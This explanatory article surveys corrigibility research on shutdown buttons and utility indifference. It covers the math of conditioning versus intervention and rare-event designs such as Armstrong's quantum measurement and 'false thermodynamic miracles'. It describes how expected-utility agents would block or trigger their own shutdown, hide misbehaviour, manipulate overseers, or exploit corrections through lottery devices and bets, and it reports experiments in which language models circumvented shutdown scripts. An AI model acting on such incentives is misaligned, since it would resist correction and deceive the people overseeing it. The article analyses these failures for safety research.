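# Rare physical events as substitutes for causal interventions in an agent's goals

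## The shutdown button, conditioning and interventions

Since 2010, several AI safety proposals have given an artificial agent a goal that counts only the worlds in which a very unlikely chance event happens. The event fixes a variable that the designers want the agent to leave alone, such as the state of a shutdown button or whether anyone reads the agent's answer. The variable has the same value in every world that counts, so the agent gains nothing by influencing it. The event is meant as a physical substitute for an intervention, which in the mathematics of causation sets a variable from outside a causal model and leaves everything that came before it unchanged.

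### Why an agent would interfere with its own button

Most of these designs assume an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each action open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would follow, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total:

E[U; a] = Σ p(o; a) · U(a, o), summed over the outcomes o of action a.

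An agent's choice depends only on how it ranks its actions, so adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change what it chooses. The rare-event designs rely heavily on this fact.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to write a utility function for such an agent when it has a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down after a press, has no incentive to cause or prevent a press, builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They chose the button as a small formal model of corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it and does not resist or manipulate them. They did not expect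 anyone to attach literal buttons to advanced systems.

An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop overseers from pressing its shutdown button. Suppose that overseers see the agent misbehave with probability 0.1. They press the button with probability 0.9 if they see misbehaviour and 0.05 if they do not. The probability of a press is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. If the agent receives utility 10 for continuing to work and 0 for shutting down, its expected utility is 8.65 when it leaves the button alone. Blocking the button raises that to 10, so the agent would give up as much as 1.35 units of utility to do it. Hiding all misbehaviour cuts the probability of a press to 0.05 and is worth up to 0.85. Persuading the overseers to press with probability 0.05 even when they see misbehaviour is worth the same amount.

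Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a less mechanical version of the same thing. Their chatbot learns to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, and if they do ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

Soares and colleagues proved that an obvious repair, rewarding the agent for shutting down, can fail in two ways. If the reward is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to cause one. In the example, let c be the utility of shutting down, and suppose the agent loses 0.5 by either blocking the button or pressing it. The agent blocks the button if c is below about 6.3, presses it if c is above about 10.6, and leaves it alone between those values. If the agent loses only 0.05 by interfering, the safe range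 shrinks to between about 9.6 and 10.1, and as the loss falls towards zero, only c = 10 is left. A very capable agent could presumably interfere with little loss. A reward that was right at the start also doesn't stay right when the agent's prospects change.

Giving an agent too much reward for being shut down can be dangerous, because the agent may then seek shutdown. Goldstein (2024) points out in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that an agent that wants to shut down and can reach its own button will push it, which makes the agent useless but harmless. An agent that cannot reach the button has to get people to press it, and might deliberately cause damage to alarm them into doing so. Goldstein acknowledges this incentive but argues that the problem is not so serious, and sees some value in a system that shuts itself down once it becomes able to escape control.

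None of this is specific to buttons. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the 2015 results follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility. This also explains why Soares and colleagues distrusted the other obvious repair, a penalty for deceiving or manipulating the programmers. An agent under that penalty still benefits from changing what the programmers believe, so it has a reason to search for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues wanted a system that never searches for such ways.

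Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses deny this. He also argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, so even if survival is useful for one goal, that does not determine what the agent does overall. Finally, he drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps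 ought to encourage shutdown.

The experiments he reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the observed resistance may therefore come from unclear instructions. The rare-event designs try to remove a different reason to resist, one that comes from the utility function itself and that clearer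 wording cannot remove.

### Seeing a press and forcing one

The target variable, B, is the variable that the agent should not try to influence. Here it is the state of the button. A designer might hope to remove the agent's incentive to influence B by having it plan as though B already had a certain value. The designer can do this in two quite different ways.

Conditioning means revising probabilities on learning that something is so. If the agent learns that somebody has pressed the button, Bayes' rule gives

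P(seen | pressed) = (0.1 × 0.9) / 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

Overseers press the shutdown button mostly when they have seen something, so a press is evidence that they have. An agent that conditions on the button not being pressed assigns a probability of about 0.01 to the overseers having seen anything.

An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(B=b), sets the variable from outside. In a causal model each variable has a mechanism that determines it from its direct causes. The intervention deletes the mechanism for B, puts the fixed value b in its place, and leaves every other mechanism alone. The overseers' observations no longer have any bearing on whether the button goes down, so a press is no longer evidence about them:

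P(seen | do(pressed)) = P(seen) = 0.1.

The textbook example, used in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), is a garden sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. In the model, turning it on removes the link from the season to the sprinkler. According to *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020), an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it, while conditioning also carries information about what happened upstream.

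The gap can be arbitrarily close to 1. If a common cause with prior probability p fully determines both B and another variable, then the other variable has probability 1 given B=1 and probability p given do(B=1). *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that these two probabilities differ, although the inequality is old.

It can also reverse a decision. Peña, in *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, gives recovery figures for 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Of those who took it 78% recovered, against 83% of those who did not, so conditioning makes the drug look harmful. But the drug was more common in the group, by gender, that recovered less often whether or not its members took it. Averaging the recovery rates within each gender over the whole population gives about 83% with the drug and 78% without. The calculation uses a general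 formula. For any outcome y that is not itself a direct cause of B,

P(y | do(B=b)) = Σ P(y | B=b, z) · P(z), summed over the values z of the direct causes of B.

Ordinary conditioning weights each term by P(z | B=b), the frequency of z among the cases where B=b came about by itself. The intervention weights each term by P(z), the overall frequency of z.

For an agent with a shutdown button, the choice between conditioning and intervening affects the definition of obedience. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if it would shut down with probability 1 under do(H=0), where H=0 stands for a human request to shut down. They contrast this with a weaker property, which requires only that the agent shuts down whenever it actually receives a request. An agent could satisfy the weaker property by making sure nobody ever asked. The definition with the do-operator also covers requests that the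 agent's own conduct has prevented.

### A chance event in place of the intervention

A formal intervention is an instruction to edit a model, and it need not correspond to anything in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes this bare "setting" of a variable from a more demanding notion, which requires an intervention to be possible in some substantial sense, though perhaps not physically. The rare-event proposals meet a stricter demand than either, because they specify an event that could really happen and would push the button.

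Causal modellers already had a similar formal device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* describes an "intervention variable", which has no causes inside the model and a single arrow, into the target. When it is "off", the target follows its usual causes, and any other value overrides them. Peña shows that conditioning on this variable in the enlarged model gives the same probabilities as editing the original model, whatever the prior probability of an intervention, even one in a million.

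In the usual theory, the switch is a non-random label for the regime in operation. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) treats such indicators this way, and warns that extending a model of passively observed data to cover interventions requires strong additional assumptions. A rare-event design makes the label a real chance variable, so the corresponding assumptions become claims about physics and people.

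Let X be a chance event of very low probability that forces B to the value b; for instance, a random device closes the circuit behind the shutdown button. Let Z stand for everything that comes before the button, including all of its ordinary causes, and let Y be any later outcome. The argument needs two conditions:

- **Independence.** X is independent of everything that precedes it, so P(z | X) = P(z).
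- **No side effects.** X affects the world only through B, so once B and Z have their values, learning that X happened changes no probability of Y.

Then, for any fixed policy of the agent:

```
P(Y | X) = Σz P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X)
         = Σz P(Y | X, B=b, z) · P(z | X)    since X forces B=b
         = Σz P(Y | B=b, z) · P(z | X)       no side effects
         = Σz P(Y | B=b, z) · P(z)           independence
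         = P(Y | do(B=b))
```

The last line is the formula from the drug example. It also follows more directly from the structure of the model. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that intervening on a variable with no causes in the model is the same as conditioning on it. X has no such causes, so conditioning on X is equivalent to making X happen, which does nothing except set B. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the disagreement between rival decision theories is over whether to condition on an event E or on an action that brings E about, and here the rare event takes the place of that action.

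Independence fails if the agent, or anything else that affects the outcome, can influence the random device, as when an operator rigs it to fire after a day of suspicious behaviour. The encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a similar case, in which an experimenter sets a barometer dial by hand after checking the true air pressure, so the dial still predicts storms. The no-side-effects condition fails if X changes anything other than the button, for example because the overseers notice that nobody touched it and react differently than they would to an ordinary press. The placebo effect is similar, because giving a patient a drug helps in a way that doesn't depend on the drug's own action.

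If X has a probability of one in a million in the button example, P(seen | X) is 0.1, the same as under the intervention. But P(seen | pressed) is still about 0.67, because X accounts for only about seven presses in every million. Adding a random device to the button therefore helps only if the agent's goal refers to X rather than to the button.

### Caring about X alone

A designer can arrange this by giving the agent some utility u in worlds where X happens and a constant C in all the others. The expected utility of an action a is then

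P(not X) · C + P(X) · E[u | X; a].

If P(X) is outside the agent's control, the first term is the same for every action, and the second is E[u | X; a] multiplied by a fixed positive number. Neither the constant nor the multiplier changes how the actions rank, so the agent chooses as if it were maximising E[u | X; a], meaning it acts as if X were certain.

The size of P(X) does not affect the agent's choice. If one action yields 10 when X happens, another yields 7, and X has a probability of one in a billion, the first action's expected utility is higher by three billionths of a unit, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. A person would ordinarily ignore such a remote possibility because more likely ones would also be at stake. This agent gets C in every other world no matter what it does, so only the outcomes where X happens matter to its choice.

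For the same reason, C has to be exactly constant. If the agent's choice between those two actions could shift its utility in the ordinary worlds by more than about three billionths, that shift could outweigh everything that happens under X. The agent must also be unable to change P(X). Otherwise it gains or loses the difference between E[u | X; a] and C for each unit of probability it moves, and the designer has only replaced a reason to tamper with the button with a reason to tamper with the random device. Finally, the agent must not learn that X has failed to happen while it still has choices to make, because from then on every action is worth C and it has no reason to prefer one over another.

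The agent's beliefs remain accurate, and an honest agent would still put the probability of X at one in a billion if asked. But an onlooker would infer different beliefs from its behaviour. An agent's effective world model is the probability distribution that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would need to make the same choices. An agent that receives u under X and C otherwise chooses as an ordinary maximiser of u would if its world model were P(Y | X; a). This is therefore the agent's effective world model, and it equals P(Y | do(B=b); a) when the two conditions hold. Later work formalised this observation as a theorem on "effective disbelief" for a robot whose reward depends on random human checks.

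Adding one consequence of a press to the button example shows how the models differ. After a press, the overseers open an investigation with probability 0.8 if they saw misbehaviour and 0.1 if they did not. They never investigate without a press.

| The agent plans with | P(pressed) | P(seen) | P(investigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| its actual beliefs | 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| beliefs conditioned on a press | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
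| do(pressed), or X | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Suppose that putting its records in order in advance lowers the agent's utility by one unit, but prevents a loss of three units if an investigation follows. An agent that conditions on a press prepares for the kind of day on which people usually press the button. It expects to prevent a loss of 1.7 units, so it puts its records in order. An agent that cares only about X expects to prevent a loss of only 0.51 units and leaves its records as they are, because it assumes an ordinary day on which the button happens to go down.

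The agent that cares only about X also has no incentive to change how readily the overseers press the button, since in the worlds it cares about, the button goes down whatever they decide. It may still have other reasons to deceive them. Hiding its misbehaviour completely would lower the probability of an investigation under X from 0.17 to 0.1, which benefits the agent if investigations are bad for it. The rare event removes only the incentives that work through the button. The argument also doesn't settle whether anyone should wire a real shutdown button to a random device, an idea that has drawn separate objections.

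## Utility indifference with and without a random event

Armstrong (2010) proposed the earliest of these designs in *Utility indifference*, and it differs slightly from the goal just described. The agent keeps its own utility function in every world, instead of receiving a constant wherever the rare event fails to happen. The designer adds a correction in some worlds so that neither result of the random event benefits the agent more than the other. Armstrong called this property utility indifference.

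### Shifting utilities after a chance measurement

In Armstrong's scenario, a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. A capable AI would plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted it to ignore them. Giving destruction the same utility as successful defection would require the designers to know the utility of defection. If they knew that, they would set it to zero or minus infinity and the problem would go away. The method therefore had to work for a utility function too complicated for its designers to understand.

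His solution puts a random event between the button and the explosives. Pressing the button triggers a quantum measurement X. With probability p, close to 1, the result is X=1 and the explosives go off. Otherwise the result is X=0, the rare event in this design, and nothing happens.

Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives an example. An AI that defects without touching the observer fails for unrelated reasons with probability 0.01. Taking control of the observer complicates the plan and raises the probability of such a failure to 0.02. Suppose success is worth 100, failure and destruction are worth 0, and p is 0.999. An ordinary maximiser expects 98 if it takes control of the observer and about 0.1 if it doesn't, so it takes control. If destruction also counts as 100, the AI expects 98 with control and 99 without, so it leaves the observer alone, and the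 explosives destroy the AI about 98.9% of the time.

Real outcomes are far more varied than this, so Armstrong needed a general rule for how much to add. Let E be the set of all worlds that share one particular history up to the measurement. E1 contains those where X=1, and E0 contains those where X=0. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility in each, weighted by probability. The corrected utility of a world ω is

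```
u′(ω) = u(ω)                     if X=0, or if nobody triggers the measurement
u′(ω) = u(ω) − U(E1) + U(E0)     if X=1
```

The average of u′ over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), the same as the average over E0. If a history leads to an average of 80 after a dud and 5 after an explosion, the rule adds 75 to every world where the explosives go off. Their ranking doesn't change, so an AI that survived the explosion would still want what it wanted before.

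Armstrong's first idea was to add the same number to the utility of every X=1 world, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could then end the AI's indifference. In an example from the discussion of the post, an AI values destruction without a backup copy at 0 and every other outcome at 2. It thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a backup. Its average utility is 1 under X=1 and 2 under X=0, so the rule adds 1 to all the X=1 worlds. If the AI then learns that it has no backup, its corrected expected utility is 1 under X=1 and 2 under X=0, so it again has a reason to prevent the explosion. Correcting each history separately adds 2 to the X=1 worlds without a backup and nothing to those with one. The AI then stays indifferent whatever it learns before the measurement.

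Before the measurement, the AI values a history that leads to it at U(E0), whatever p is. The AI therefore plans as an ordinary maximiser of u would if it were certain that the explosives would fail. One commenter pointed out that the designers could get the same behaviour by editing the AI's beliefs, giving all X=1 worlds a prior probability of zero and scaling up the X=0 worlds. Armstrong agreed, but disliked making an AI believe impossible things. It might work out that people had tampered with its prior and change it back. He also hoped to use indifference on a question-answering AI, with a quantum process that would very occasionally erase an answer before anyone saw it. If the designers had edited that AI's prior, it would know after an erasure that something impossible had happened. Correcting the utility function changes an AI's behaviour while keeping its beliefs accurate. Armstrong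 and O’Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, later distinguished this "effective disbelief" from other aims of indifference methods, such as a smooth change from one reward function to another.

Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly because p has to stay constant. A probability that only expresses ignorance changes as the AI learns more. For example, the chance that some distant digit of pi is a 7 is one in ten only until somebody computes it. The other reason is that U(E0) is a ratio, the total probability-weighted utility of the X=0 worlds divided by their total probability. If the AI worked out in advance that X=0 could not happen, both numbers would be zero and the correction would be zero divided by zero. The explosives must also have some chance of failing, because if they were certain to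 go off, there would be no X=0 worlds from which to calculate U(E0).

The correction covers only this one measurement. The commenter who had suggested editing the prior objected that the AI would still avoid alarming the observer, who might telephone the power plant or press some other button. The commenter argued that the AI would look cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure, and by then the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong replied that the explosives might still help, since the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people time. He accepted, though, that the example "wasn't ideal". He also expected a self-modifying AI with a corrected utility function to replace that function only with another corrected one, but warned that the AI might, for example, raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the measurement never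 takes place.

### Correcting on the button itself

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, used a version without the random event. Let u be the agent's normal utility function and v one that rewards a safe shutdown. Let s=1 mean that the overseers give the shutdown command, and s=0 that they don't. The combined utility W after a first action a is

```
W = u                                        if s=0
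W = v − E[v | s=1; a] + E[u | s=0; a]        if s=1
```

The correction is a fixed number by the time the command arrives, so it doesn't affect what the agent does next, and the agent shuts down. It also adapts to the agent's prospects, which a fixed reward for shutting down cannot do. Its effect on the first action follows from taking the two cases separately:

```
E[W | s=0; a] = E[u | s=0; a]
E[W | s=1; a] = E[v | s=1; a] − E[v | s=1; a] + E[u | s=0; a]
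              = E[u | s=0; a]
so  E[W; a]   = E[u | s=0; a]
```

The agent values both cases equally, so it will not give up any utility to make a command more or less likely. It chooses its first action as an ordinary maximiser of u would if it knew that no command was coming. *Utility indifference*, a survey on the reference site Arbital, attributes this general kind of correction to Armstrong's 2010 report. But the correction in that report depends on the result of a random measurement, whereas the correction in this formula depends on the target variable, and the agent can often decide what the target variable is evidence of.

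In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then implies heads, so E[u | s=0; a] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

Benja Fallenstein, another co-author, later worked through the same trick with a lottery. Suppose that buying a ticket lowers the agent's utility by 1 and gives it a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 500,000. The agent can also give up another 10 units to build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. If it only buys the ticket, the overseers' decision is independent of the draw, and the plan is worth 500,000/1,000,000 − 1 = −0.5. If it also builds the device, the button stays unpressed only when the ticket has won, so the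 plan is worth 500,000 − 11 = 499,989. The agent therefore does both. In all but one case in a million, the ticket loses and the agent shuts down, 11 units worse off. The correction credits it with 499,989 in those worlds too, so W records no loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also a co-author, calls this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely things happen by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever they don't. An agent that planned with do(s=0) would not do this, because the intervention cuts the connection between the ticket and the button. The ticket keeps its one-in-a-million chance, and the whole plan is worth −10.5. Soares and colleagues noted that the problem resembles one in evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of recommending acts merely because they would be good news. They suggested that some kind of counterfactual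 reasoning might fix the problem.

The same incentive can lead the agent to act against its overseers. If they tend to shut it down after what it considers good luck, it has a reason to change that tendency. After bad luck, an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button has the same reason as a shutdown-seeking agent to alarm people into pressing it.

Giving the two cases fixed weights doesn't help. Arbital describes an agent that maximises 0.75 · E[u | s=0; a] + 0.25 · E[v | s=1; a], whatever the real probability of a press. The agent learns that an asteroid has a 0.99 probability of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad under u. It takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then acts as if the probability of a strike had fallen to 0.25.

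The formula also gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines stop on command would take a little extra effort. Leaving that feature out could be disastrous according to v, but the calculation both adds and subtracts E[v | s=1; a], so the disaster cancels out and the agent leaves the feature out to save effort. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes an agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

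### The random event as a separate variable

Fallenstein then modelled something closer to Armstrong's original proposal. As well as the command s, there is a random event x, and the agent is supposed to switch to v only if s=1 and x=1. One can think of a wire that carries the command to the agent and almost always works. The rare event is x=0, in which the wire fails, and the agent carries on with u even though the overseers have told it to stop. The combined utility is now

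```
W = u                                                if s=0 or x=0
W = v − E[v | s=1, x=1; a] + E[u | s=1, x=0; a]      if s=1 and x=1
```

When there is no command, the expected value of W is E[u | s=0; a], as before. When there is a command, the agent either receives u because the wire has failed, which is worth E[u | s=1, x=0; a] on average, or receives the corrected v, which the formula makes worth exactly the same. Therefore

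E[W; a] = P(s=0; a) · E[u | s=0; a] + P(s=1; a) · E[u | s=1, x=0; a].

This is the expectation of u under a new probability distribution q, which is the agent's effective world model. For any outcome o,

q(o; a) = P(s=0; a) · P(o | s=0; a) + P(s=1; a) · P(o | s=1, x=0; a).

The distribution q removes all the probability from the case where a command gets through, and stretches the tiny case where the wire fails until it fills the gap. In the button example of the previous section, the overseers press with probability 0.135. If the wire fails once in a million times, the three distributions are:

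| | Actual beliefs | Correction on the button | Correction on x (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 0.865 | 1 | 0.865 |
| Command, wire fails | 0.000000135 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Command gets through | 0.134999865 | 0 | 0 |
| Overseers saw misbehaviour | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

An agent with the simpler correction acts as if the overseers would be content, because content overseers don't press the button. With the random event, the agent correctly predicts how often and why the overseers would press the button, and is in effect wrong only about whether the command will reach it.

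The lottery trick fails here as long as x is independent of the draw and of the command. Suppose again that the agent buys the ticket and builds the device. If the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and q replaces the actual outcome with a world in which the wire has failed. The ticket has lost in that world too, so the probability of winning is still one in a million, and the plan is worth −10.5.

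Fallenstein could not see a way to build an improbability drive under these conditions, but was not sure whether it could be proved impossible. There is a short proof for any event Z that x does not affect. Independence gives P(Z | s=1, x=0; a) = P(Z | s=1; a), and substituting this into the definition of q gives q(Z; a) = P(Z; a). The agent therefore in effect uses the correct probability for every such event, whatever devices it attaches to the button.

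Armstrong had already answered the lottery objection in 2010. A commenter on his post imagined an agent building a helper that would play a lottery and try to kill the agent if it lost. An agent indifferent to dying would then count on winning. Armstrong replied that his agent was indifferent only to the result of the quantum measurement. The helper could only set off the detonator, and by then the lottery would already be lost, whether or not the explosives worked. The commenter withdrew the objection, but it does apply to the 2015 version, because that version removes the random event.

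It also becomes valid if the agent can influence x. The agent can press the button itself, so that s=1, and rig the wire to work unless the ticket wins. Then x=0 implies a win, and the agent acts as if winning were certain. Partial control may be enough. Suppose the agent cannot prevent natural failures but can cut the wire when the ticket wins. If natural failures and wins each have a one-in-a-million chance, about half of all failures come from a winning ticket, and the plan is worth about 250,000. If the wire naturally failed only once in a billion times, the effective chance of winning would be 99.9%. Making the event rarer therefore makes the design more fragile, because the agent needs less influence to cause more failures than occur naturally. A quantum measurement that the agent cannot touch is much safer than a wire that anybody could cut.

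Under Fallenstein's formula, as under the 2015 version, the agent is indifferent to v. Because v no longer appears in E[W; a], the agent still has no reason, before any command arrives, to make its construction machinery obey one.

### A bet on the random event

Even when x is independent and out of the agent's reach, the agent acts as if x=0 were likely, though it is almost impossible. Fallenstein described how the agent could lose everything as a result. Suppose the wire fails with a probability of only one in 10^100. The agent finds a businessperson who owns ten times as much as it does, promises to make sure somebody presses its shutdown button, and offers a bet: the agent hands over all its assets if the wire works, and the businessperson hands over all of theirs if it fails. The businessperson gladly accepts, and the agent loses all it has.

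Under q, the agent cannot lose this bet once it has arranged for a press, because x=0 is then certain. It would want to bet even without arranging one. With a press probability of 0.135 and utility proportional to assets, the bet is worth 0.135 × 10 − 0.865 × 1 = 0.485 times everything it owns. Arranging the press raises this to 10 times everything it owns. The bet gives the agent a strong reason to press its own button, which is one of the things the correction was supposed to prevent. Fallenstein also tried a variant that avoids conditioning on a command that some actions rule out, and the same bet remained attractive.

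The bet works because q differs from a true intervention. Here the target variable B is whether the command reaches the agent. The intervention do(B=0) disconnects the agent from its wire and changes nothing else, and q gives the same probabilities as do(B=0) for everything that x affects only through B. But an agent that planned with do(B=0) would still put the chance of a natural failure at one in 10^100, so it would refuse to bet on one. The businessperson's offer lets x affect the agent's assets without going through B. The agent can therefore break the no-side-effects condition of the previous section itself, by signing a contract.

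A true intervention would not prevent every bad gamble, though. The agent could still waste resources on an ordinary purchase, with no eccentric businessperson involved. Suppose the overseers will shut the agent down with probability 0.5, and it can pay 8 units for supplies that will be worth 10 if it is still running next month. On its actual beliefs, the purchase loses 3 units on average. An agent that plans with q, or with do(B=0), is certain it will be running next month, so it expects to gain 2.

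The agent has made no mistake as judged by W. Its beliefs are accurate, and it knows that it will almost certainly hand over its assets. But in the worlds where it does so, the correction credits it with the average value of u in the worlds where the wire failed, including the winnings. The credit would have been smaller if it had refused the bet, so it has no reason to regret the bet afterwards, and calling it deluded would be misleading. However, the bet is ruinous as judged by u, which was supposed to represent the work that the designers wanted done. They live in the world where the wire works, and there the assets are gone. Whoever wrote W as a way of getting u pursued safely made the mistake.

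An agent that receives a constant utility C in every world without the rare event would likewise give up anything it owned in those worlds for a slight gain in the worlds where the event occurs.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no correction can, in general, remove the bad bets and keep the indifference. The proof uses two conditions on an agent that should pursue u and be indifferent to some event. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected u. Under "weak indifference", if one action has a higher expected u than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, regardless of how the two actions affect the event's probability.

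In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues so well for peace that whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a little extra to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | u if Northland wins | u if Southland wins | P(Northland wins) | Expected u |
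|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer the bet on Southland, 0.8 against 0.1. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending that bet to Southland, because the bet then yields 0.1 more whoever wins. With the courier in Southland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer a bet on Northland, and weak indifference requires it to prefer sending that bet to Northland. This is the first row again, so the agent's preferences are circular. The construction works for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so an agent with consistent preferences must violate one of the conditions in some situation.

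The 2015 formula satisfies weak indifference but violates sane betting. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent that wants paperclips and can bet on its own shutdown. The bet is sealed, and nobody will open it for 364 days. The agent will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. Fallenstein's version also violates sane betting, with respect to x. No action changes the probability of x, so sane betting would require the agent always to choose the action with the highest expected u, and the businessperson's bet shows that it doesn't.

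One commenter on the proof thought that sane betting was too strong a requirement, because nobody wants an agent with a shutdown button to make contingency plans that secure good outcomes for itself after the button is pressed. Someone replied that the commenter's agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button. The commenter has a point about contingency plans, but the people who own the million dollars would bear the loss. The proof's recommendation is to look for designs that violate the conditions only in limited ways. The random event limits the violation somewhat, because q differs from the agent's actual beliefs only about x and what x affects. How much the agent can lose then depends on how much it controls and on who is willing to trade with it.

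## A signal that almost never fails, used to create a false belief or a low-impact baseline

Armstrong later dropped the correction terms and gave every world without the rare event the same constant utility C. He used this simpler goal to make an AI behave as if it held a false belief chosen by its designers. The AI could be much cleverer than the designers and know everything they knew, and it still had to react sensibly when the "belief" turned out to be wrong. That last requirement is hard to meet because the agent has no reason to prefer any action once it learns that the rare event has not happened. Armstrong therefore chose a rare event that can leave everything looking exactly as if it had not happened.

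### A fluke that changes nothing

The designers send a signal to a second AI along a wire that passes through a noisy gas. The second AI starts only if it receives the ON code, a particular string of 100 binary digits, and erases itself if it receives anything else. The signal almost always gets through, but very occasionally the gas molecules happen to replace it with 100 random digits. This is the rare event X, a kind of coincidence that Armstrong called a thermodynamic miracle. He assumed that the first AI could neither cause X nor make it more likely. The first AI receives an ordinary utility u if X happens and C if it doesn't.

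The designers then send ON. Before the signal arrives, the first AI fully expects it to get through. But only the worlds where X happens affect its choice, and in those worlds the 100 random digits match the ON code with probability 2^-100. The first AI therefore acts as if the second AI will stay off.

When ON arrives, either the signal passed through the gas untouched, or the gas erased it and wrote exactly the same digits again. The first AI knows that the signal almost certainly passed through untouched, but in that case its utility is C whatever it does, so it acts as if the gas had rewritten the signal. Since the second AI is running either way, the first AI makes the same plans as an ordinary maximiser of u that had watched the second AI start. Armstrong calls the design "false thermodynamic miracles" because the AI acts as if a miracle had happened, although it almost certainly did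 not.

If X has a probability of one in a trillion, the AI's actual and effective probabilities are:

| | Actual | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Before: the second AI will start | almost 1 | 8 × 10^-31 |
| After ON arrives: the second AI is running | 1 | 1 |
| After ON arrives: the gas rewrote the signal | 8 × 10^-43 | 1 |

The AI knows from the beginning that it will almost certainly have to change course, but it doesn't prepare to. Suppose it starts a job that it will have to undo if the second AI starts, and undoing it would lose 3 units. It could avoid this loss by giving up 0.001 units to prepare. In the worlds it cares about, this precaution saves only 3 × 2^-100 units on average, so the AI doesn't take it. The designers then almost certainly lose the 3 units.

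One of Armstrong's readers at first thought that C had to be low, and that the AI would act only if 2^-100 times its utility exceeded C. The reader also expected the AI to go into standby on seeing ON, because it would know that X hadn't happened. Others explained that the size of C doesn't matter and that ON doesn't rule X out, and the reader later agreed. Another reader asked about a miracle in the wrong place, such as one that rewrites the zeros after the code. If that counted as X, the AI would care about worlds in which its ON signal had got through normally. Armstrong replied that the definition of X has to specify where X occurs.

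A third reader mistook the proposal for a way to run a test copy of an AI in a sealed box, and worried that the copy would try to escape. Someone pointed out that the design doesn't involve a box. The reader also worried, correctly, that the AI would sacrifice anything in worlds without the miracle to gain a little in worlds with it, as in the businessperson's bet.

Editing the AI's prior would have a less lasting effect than changing its utility function. If the designers give the AI a prior of 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads, its estimate moves back towards 1/2 as it studies the coin. If they instead double its utility in the worlds where the coin lands heads, it goes on acting as if the probability were 2/3, however much it learns.

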